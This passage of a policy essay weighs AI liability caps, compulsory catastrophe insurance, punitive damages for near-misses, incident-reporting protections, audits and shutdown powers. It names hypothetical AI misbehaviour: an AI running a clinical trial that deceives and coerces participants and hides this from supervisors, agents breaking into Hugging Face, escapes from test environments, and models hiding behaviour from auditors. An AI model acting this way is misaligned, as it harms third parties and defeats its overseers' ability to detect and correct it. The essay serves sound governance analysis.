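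2. **The other reactors.** If the damage is greater, the owner of every large reactor contributes up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this raises about $15 billion. A surcharge of 5% can bring the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion.
3. **Congress.** The industry owes nothing more. Congress must decide whether to pay for further damage, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

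In exchange for the cap, plant owners take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, including any that their suppliers might otherwise bear. After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defenses. Victims therefore don't have to prove carelessness or work out which contractor made the faulty part.

The scheme has paid quickly, though only for accidents small enough for the first layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The total, including legal costs, was about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If a larger accident required the whole second layer, collecting it would take more than six years, because owners pay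 no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year.

The cap could also prove far too low. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. For a similar accident at one American site, the cap would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy to the nuclear industry, because the public bears the risk of any damage above it.

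*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes the same layers for AI, with private insurers and the industry paying first and the government covering the excess. It argues that the government could demand security measures and transparency in return. Copying the scheme would be difficult for at least two reasons. If five frontier developers shared a $15 billion layer, each would owe $3 billion, about nineteen times what a reactor's owner owes. Insured events would also be harder to identify. A release of radiation is easy to recognize, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an insured "AI incident".

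Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, objects to the cap. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an AI system that stays safe however capable it becomes, so Weil wants developers to keep bearing the cost of the worst outcomes. In the example, if the law limited the developer's liability to $500 million, the precaution would save it only $30 million and would no longer be worth its $40 million cost. Trout replies that a high enough cap does little damage, because even larger liabilities probably wouldn't make developers much more careful. A legislature that wants to use insurance for prevention should therefore set any cap well above the assets of the companies it covers.

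### A narrow insurance requirement

Trout warns against a broad rule that would make thousands of businesses buy, say, $100 million of cover for every kind of AI accident. Under such a rule, insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, compete on price and wait to see what happened. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have no reason to challenge it.

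Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy cover, only for named catastrophes, and for at least $2 billion each. The law would ban captives and most of the usual exclusions. Since the ordinary market probably couldn't supply such policies, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, it could force the insurance industry to create a joint insurer. Each member of a mutual would lose money when another was careless, so it would have good reason to check on the others.

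At the premiums of 6% to 10% that insurers mentioned for smaller amounts, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year. The leading companies could afford this. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and could benefit from compulsory cover, though AIUC didn't fund the research. The proposal doesn't resolve the risk that a mutual run by a handful of developers might set lenient standards for all of them. An independent auditor, or a government seat on the mutual's board, would reduce that risk.

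### Charging for catastrophes that nobody could pay for

Some possible harms exceed what any company, insurer or perhaps government could pay for. The threat of damages afterwards cannot deter a developer from causing them, because by then the developer would be bankrupt or the courts would no longer function. Weil therefore proposes making the developer pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

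Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each of them $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that releasing such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each injured participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

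Existing American law is an obstacle to such a large punitive award. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. A legislature could remove the malice requirement, as Weil suggests, but not the constitutional limit.

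Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts would estimate the risk inconsistently, and that developers might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. This is a serious problem because the award depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can measure. A jury that put the risk at 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that put it at 2% would award $20 billion. Weil answers that every policy on catastrophic risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. This reply is fair but incomplete, because a regulator can apply one estimate to every developer and revise it, while each jury has to make a new one.

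The size of the award is also a problem. In the example, releasing the system creates $2 billion of expected harm whether or not the clinical trial goes wrong. If only one release in ten leads to a smaller harm that anyone can sue over, and the court then awards $2 billion, the developer's expected payment is $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. By the reasoning that justified triple damages, the award would have to be $20 billion, which few developers could pay.

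Readers of Weil's forum essay *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* also objected that developers might learn to prevent the small incidents and leave the large risks alone. Weil agrees that this could happen, and would award punitive damages only where the best way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. In the clinical trial, training the system not to deceive its supervisors would do both, whereas requiring a person to sign each consent form would prevent only the small harm. Weil also concedes that the proposal works badly if developers expect catastrophes to arrive without warning.

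Trout would have the government charge every developer above a set level of computing power a fee in advance for each training run. The fee would be based on a regular survey of experts about the chance of specified disasters. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the experts had predicted, though Trout acknowledges that this method needs more testing. The fee would apply even to developers who never cause a small incident, and it would avoid the constitutional limit on punitive damages. But Weil doubts that anyone could calculate such a charge, because outsiders can't easily see how much each of a developer's actions adds to the risk.

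### Does liability reduce accidents?

The arithmetic assumes that companies respond to expected costs, and research on accidents in other fields gives this mixed support. Some of the better evidence comes from American states that changed their rules at different times. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) estimates that "no-fault" laws, which limit injured people's right to sue the other driver, increased traffic deaths by about 6%. It also finds that insuring more drivers led to more deaths, which fits Shavell's warning about insurers who can't observe how much care their customers take.

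Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, found a similar pattern in childbirth. Complications of labor increased when states capped damages for pain and suffering, and fell when states brought what each defendant paid closer to its own share of the harm. This suggests that doctors take more care when what they owe depends on their own conduct.

Liability did little good in the case of small aircraft. Since 1994, American manufacturers have been largely exempt from claims over a small plane once it is 18 years old. If the threat of lawsuits had been keeping these planes safe, accidents should have increased at that age. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that they decreased, apparently because owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer expect compensation. But this is better evidence about old planes than about new designs,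 since a manufacturer can do little about a plane it sold 18 years ago.

The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* explains why liability might do little to make some products safer. If customers fully understand the risks, they will pay more for a safer product, and companies will supply it without the threat of a lawsuit. Liability can do more in the pharmacy's case, because few of its customers could judge how often its app gets a dose wrong. It can do the most when an agent harms a third party such as Hugging Face, which never chose the product and can't take its business elsewhere. Trout likewise expects insurance to bring the greatest benefit in large accidents that hurt people other than customers.

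None of this research concerns AI developers. Drivers and doctors have accidents often enough for insurers to price the risk, while a frontier developer may never have caused a billion-dollar harm. Based on this evidence, liability will probably affect routine errors, but the evidence is little help in predicting whether it will prevent a catastrophe.

### Strict liability, negligence and immunity

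The choice between strict liability and negligence also changes a developer's incentives. Some bills would instead give a developer immunity from lawsuits over certain harms if it met a list of conditions. The table assumes that victims trace every attack, that the developer can pay, and that a court would consider the $40 million precaution reasonable care.

| Rule | What the precaution saves the developer | Expected yearly harm left with victims | What a court must find out |
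|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict liability** | $60 million | None | Who caused the harm, and how much |
| **Negligence** | $100 million | $40 million | Also whether the developer took reasonable care |
| **Immunity for publishing documents** | Nothing | $100 million | Whether the developer published them |

The saving is larger under negligence because a careful developer is not liable even for the 4% risk that remains. Shavell showed that this makes negligence more effective against developers with few assets. With $500 million in assets, the developer in the example would buy the precaution under negligence, where it reduces expected liability by $50 million, but not under strict liability, where the reduction is only $30 million.

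That advantage depends on the court learning whether the developer took the precaution, which it doesn't need to know under strict liability. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to invent new precautions, whereas negligence, Weil argues, only pushes them to adopt established ones. Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who worry that strict liability could hinder innovation. Weil answers that it discourages a project only when the risks outweigh the benefits, and that governments can subsidize AI research that benefits everyone. This assumes that courts get the damages roughly right, and a 0.2% chance of catastrophe is harder to put a figure on than a hospital bill.

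Strict liability with compulsory insurance seems the best choice for harm that autonomous agents cause to outsiders, because the victims had no say in the risk and have almost no access to the evidence. The insurance covers damages that the developer lacks the assets to pay.

### Proposals in the United States

The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, comes closest to this. According to Transformer, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That appears to cover the attack on Hugging Face, even without proof that the developer was careless. It may not help the pharmacy's customer, because she used the product herself.

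She would gain more from the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective design or a failure to warn. Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

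In September 2026, senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. An advantage of criminal liability over damages is that it can reach the executive who made the decision, even if the company is bankrupt. But prosecutors must usually prove a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, so it would probably apply only to the worst cases.

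Senate negotiators were discussing a different approach that month, a legal duty on AI companies to design safe products. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that federal courts would have a role. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This is close to a negligence rule, except that the government would check before anyone is hurt. It would put the burden of producing evidence on the company that has it, but would not by itself compensate anyone.

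Other bills would limit liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing its model and how it is meant to behave. Publishing these documents doesn't make the model safer, and a developer that had already qualified would save nothing by also spending $40 million on a precaution. The bill's supporters can reasonably say, though, that a doctor should check an AI system's advice before relying on it.

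Immunity works better if a developer can qualify only by taking the precaution. In the example, a developer would then spend $40 million to avoid $100 million in expected damages. But the legislature or regulator would have to know in advance which precautions matter and check that developers had taken them, and this requires the inside information that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

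*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft Senate negotiators discussed would also override state AI laws. The effect on developers' liability depends largely on whether "state AI laws" includes ordinary tort law, which injured people now rely on for most claims against developers. If a federal act displaced those claims and left enforcement to the commerce secretary, a developer could owe damages only where Congress had created a new right to sue.

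## Preventing reports, audits and lawsuits from obstructing one another

An incident report, an audit and a lawsuit can each produce evidence for the other two. Suppose a pharmacist notices in March that the pharmacy's app has recommended ten times the correct dose, and stops the customer from taking it. If the developer reports this near miss, the regulator can order an audit of the app's dosing answers. The auditor warns the developer in April that the error is common, and in June another customer suffers liver damage. In a lawsuit, she can use the April warning to show that the developer knew of the danger. Her lawyers may also find records of older overdoses in the developer's files, and the regulator can then ask why nobody reported them.

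Secrecy often keeps evidence from lawsuits from reaching the regulator. Wei and Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that manufacturers have used protective orders and confidential settlements to avoid disclosing product defects. A law could let claimants' lawyers send the regulator evidence of an unreported incident even if the settlement forbids it.

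More seriously, these connections give the developer a reason not to create evidence. If it had never reported the near miss, the customer might have had no April warning to show a jury.

### How companies avoid creating evidence

The best evidence of this behavior comes from companies that hackers have broken into. These companies usually hire lawyers, who then hire technical investigators, partly because American law lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers out of court. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. About half of the 23 lawyers said they routinely told investigators not to write a final report. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to record everything the company had done wrong.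 Lawyers also often told investigators not to recommend improvements.

These reports seem to have become rarer because court rulings made them easier for claimants to obtain. After a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, one lawyer went from having written reports in about 75% of cases to having them in fewer than 25%. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarizes later rulings and repeats a lawyer's advice to assume that communications with investigators will not stay private. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are, but the lawyers were open about their motives.

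*Underwriting the Agent Economy* sees no reason to expect AI companies to behave differently. They may be even more tempted, because a developer whose agent hacks someone else is likely to be the main defendant, whereas a hacked company is partly a victim. A developer could skip a test it expects its model to fail, discuss bad results only by phone, or put off deciding that an event counts as an incident.

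### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation has dealt with a similar problem for fifty years. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots.

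The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, started a voluntary reporting program in 1975. Eisenbraun writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) that the program ran for about a year "without result". Pilots' groups distrusted the FAA, partly because they believed it had manipulated data from an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the program.

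FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules:

- NASA receives the reports and removes anything that could identify the people involved. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt and keeps no copy.
- The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their license.
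- To qualify, the reporter must prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.
- The waiver excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, and conduct that shows a lack of competence or qualifications. It also excludes anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

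Originally, one timely report gave immunity to everyone involved in the incident, not just the person who sent it. In 1979, the head of the FAA proposed ending this "blanket immunity", which the agency believed was preventing it from enforcing its rules. Aviation groups objected strongly, and the two sides reached a compromise. Today's waiver protects only a person who has filed a report.

The exclusion of accidents is especially useful for AI law. With the same exclusion, a developer could get protection for reporting the pharmacist's discovery in March but not for the customer's injury in June. The FAA's waiver also covers only the agency's own penalties, so it doesn't limit an injured person's right to sue.

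### Does protection increase reporting?

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. The contrast with the failed 1975 program suggests that protection helps, but we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from immunity, because the FAA also brought in NASA and persuaded the main aviation organizations to support the new system.

In 1997, a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. The number of reports in 1998 was half that in 1996 (Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark, 2007). These are only two annual figures from one country, but the drop was large and followed a specific loss of confidentiality. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, likewise say that reporting falls sharply, or stops, when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who report.

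In August 2001, Denmark introduced a compulsory, confidential aviation reporting system that did not punish individuals for reporting, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). European Union aviation law also makes reporting compulsory and protects people who report, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026). A legislature can therefore require AI developers to report near misses without punishing them for what they report.

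NASA runs a similar system for American railroads, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies joined. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from disclosure in lawsuits, though people don't always do what they say they will in surveys.

Mandatory reporting can work too. Wei and Heim cite research finding that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Some laws had exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. These figures measure harm rather than reporting, but they suggest that a firm duty to report can change what companies do.

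Most of the evidence for protection concerns individuals who fear losing a job or license, but a developer is more likely to weigh the consequences of reporting against those of staying silent.

### Comparing confidentiality, leniency and penalties

Suppose an incident would cost the developer $40 million in damages if the victims learned the facts. If the developer hides the incident, there is a 25% chance that it will come out anyway, and the developer will then owe the damages plus a penalty for concealment. If the developer files a report that the victims can read, it will certainly have to pay the damages. If the report is confidential and the victims can't use it in court, suppose they have a 40% chance of finding enough other evidence to win.

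| Rule | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| **Open report, $1 million penalty** | $40 million | $10.25 million |
| **Protected report, $1 million penalty** | $16 million | $10.25 million |
| **Protected report, $30 million penalty** | $16 million | $17.5 million |
| **Open report, $130 million penalty** | $40 million | $42.5 million |

With California's maximum penalty of $1 million, the developer would hide the incident even if the law protected its report. It would report only if the penalty exceeded $24 million with protection, or $120 million without it. Victims would do better with the larger penalty and no protection, because they would receive the full $40 million. The EU could already fine the largest developers that much, but the American states could not.

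However, heavily penalizing developers for hiding what they know makes ignorance more attractive. A developer that never tests its app's dosing answers has no bad results to conceal. Higher penalties therefore need to come with duties to monitor models and keep records, and with a deadline that, like the FAA's, starts when the developer should have known.

Reducing the regulator's penalty for developers that report promptly is the least harmful concession, because it takes nothing from victims. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours for candid early reports, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests regulatory "good faith" credits or liability protection for companies that disclose near misses. But a developer that mainly fears lawsuits will gain little from a smaller fine, particularly where the maximum fine is only $1 million.

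IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour from legal liability arising from participation in a reporting scheme. This could be reasonable if it means only that reporting creates no new liability. If it also covered the harm described in the report, a developer could avoid compensating an injured customer by reporting the incident, and the customer would bear the cost of encouraging honest reporting.

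A better compromise is to bar the report from court but not the facts in it. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar rule for cyberattacks that would keep a company's investigation confidential but require the company to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. The NTSB's rules already separate the board's conclusions from its factual reports. Under such a rule, the customer in the pharmacy case could not show a jury the developer's analysis of its mistakes, but she could still obtain the March conversation, the model version, the test results and the messages that staff sent at the time. The law should make clear that attaching an existing document to a report does not make it secret, because otherwise developers will attach everything.

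The best combination appears to be a protected report, a reduced fine for filing it on time, and a much larger penalty for concealment. Wei and Heim warn that a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment well. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, also wants separate channels for sharing information and reporting incidents. Near misses could go to a body that cannot impose fines, and reports of actual harm to the regulator. The forum's members have an interest in keeping sensitive information from regulators, but aviation has successfully separated reports this way.

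### What victims and researchers lose

Victims can reasonably object that confidentiality hides the evidence they need to discover they have a claim. Developers should therefore be required to notify injured people and breached companies directly, and only the developers' analysis should stay confidential. A near miss has no injured person to notify, but it can still matter to someone the same fault injures later. This is another reason to keep the underlying records available.

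Researchers would lose more. NASA publishes reports without names, but fewer than 20% of those it receives enter its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, so outsiders see only a selection made by NASA's staff. The system can still produce warnings without identifying anyone. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280, and one early alert led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery in rain.

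Reports are much harder to make anonymous when there are only a few frontier developers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing written accounts with standard categories broad enough that each contains many reports. But researchers would learn very little about an unusual failure from categories that broad. A time limit on confidentiality would be more useful. The regulator could publish the technical facts once the developer has fixed the flaw, or after a year at most, unless publication would still help an attacker. New York, which exempts incident reports from its public records law, could add such a limit and still keep reports confidential at first.

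### Should passing an audit reduce liability?

Some lawmakers and researchers have proposed protecting developers from certain lawsuits if they pass an audit. This would give developers a reason to accept audits and make their legal risks more predictable. But the value of the protection depends on how hard the audit is to pass.

Take the developer whose agents have a 10% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, a chance that a $40 million precaution would cut to 4%. Suppose that passing an audit gives the developer complete immunity, and that a strict auditor would insist on the precaution while a lenient one would not. Both audits would give the same immunity, so the developer would choose the lenient auditor and save the $40 million. The expected harm to everyone else would remain $100 million a year, and strict auditors would lose customers.

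Brundage and colleagues strongly support audits but warn against giving companies a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not plausibly prevent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for other duties.

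A narrower rule would remove punitive damages after a successful audit but leave compensation in place. But if victims could trace only one attack in three, the precaution would no longer be worth its cost to the developer. The narrower rule is therefore safe only where victims can easily trace the harm or the auditor has checked the relevant precaution.

Treating the audit as evidence would be simpler. In a negligence case, the developer could show the jury that it had passed, and the claimant could show who chose the auditor and what the auditor could not examine. A pass under Illinois's law would carry limited weight, because it would not show that the developer's safety framework was any good.

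Developers may also resist audits because a critical finding proves that they knew about a problem. A law could give them 60 days to fix it, during which the finding could not support punitive damages. Anyone injured in that time could still claim compensation, and a developer that ignored the finding would lose the protection.

Auditors also need some protection. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer whose share price fell after an honest report could sue the auditor, and that auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They recommend a safe harbour for auditors who follow good practice, provided it does not free both the developer and the auditor from liability. If the law protected both after an auditor missed the dosing error, the injured customer would have nobody to sue.

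### Matching the tools to the risks

Reports, audits and lawsuits have different strengths because some harms are easy to test for, some are visible only to the victim, and some leave evidence mainly on the developer's computers.

| Risk | Tool that can act first | What it needs to observe | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biased decisions** | Outside audit | Decisions about similar people in different groups | Small samples, falsified answers or tools that nobody knows are in use |
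| **Harm to a chatbot user** | Outside audit for common failures; otherwise a lawsuit | Replies to realistic conversations; the user's transcript and injury | Tests may miss dangers that develop over months, and causation is hard to prove |
| **An agent breaking into another company** | Near-miss report | Escapes from test environments, stolen credentials and security alerts | The developer may not notice or report them |
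| **An irreversible catastrophe** | Audit with power to stop the system | Dangerous abilities, weak controls and earlier near misses | The auditor may miss hidden behavior or lack the power to act |

An audit usually has to come first for biased decisions, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the system treated other people. A chatbot user's family may have the whole conversation but no way to test the product before the harm occurs. In the agent's case, even the victim may know very little. Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the July break-in without knowing where it came from.

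Lawsuits and reports of past harm cannot control the risk of an irreversible catastrophe on their own. Damages cannot restore what people have lost, even if the developer could pay them. A report written afterwards can prevent a second disaster, but that is little use if the harm from the first is permanent. The threat of liability may still encourage developers to take care beforehand, particularly if courts award extra damages for near-catastrophes, but somebody also needs the authority to intervene before a catastrophe happens.

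A near miss can justify doing so. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If a particular catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year and near misses were 300 times as common, a regulator could expect about three near misses a year. A regulator that waited for the catastrophe itself would wait a century on average and fail to prevent it. But the ratio may be completely different for AI, and a sudden failure or a model that hides its behavior might give no warning. An absence of near misses is therefore weak evidence of safety.

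Regulators can rely on these warnings only if developers have to report them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that in California, this requirement depends on the deception clause.

Even a prompt report achieves little if nobody can stop the system. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. For AI agents, people more often lacked the technical ability to stop them than the legal authority. Perez also examined 40 laws and other governance documents from several countries and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. A near-miss law for frontier developers should therefore let the regulator order an immediate audit and suspend the test or release during the audit. It should also require developers to show in advance that they can shut down every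 copy of an agent, including any that have reached someone else's computers.
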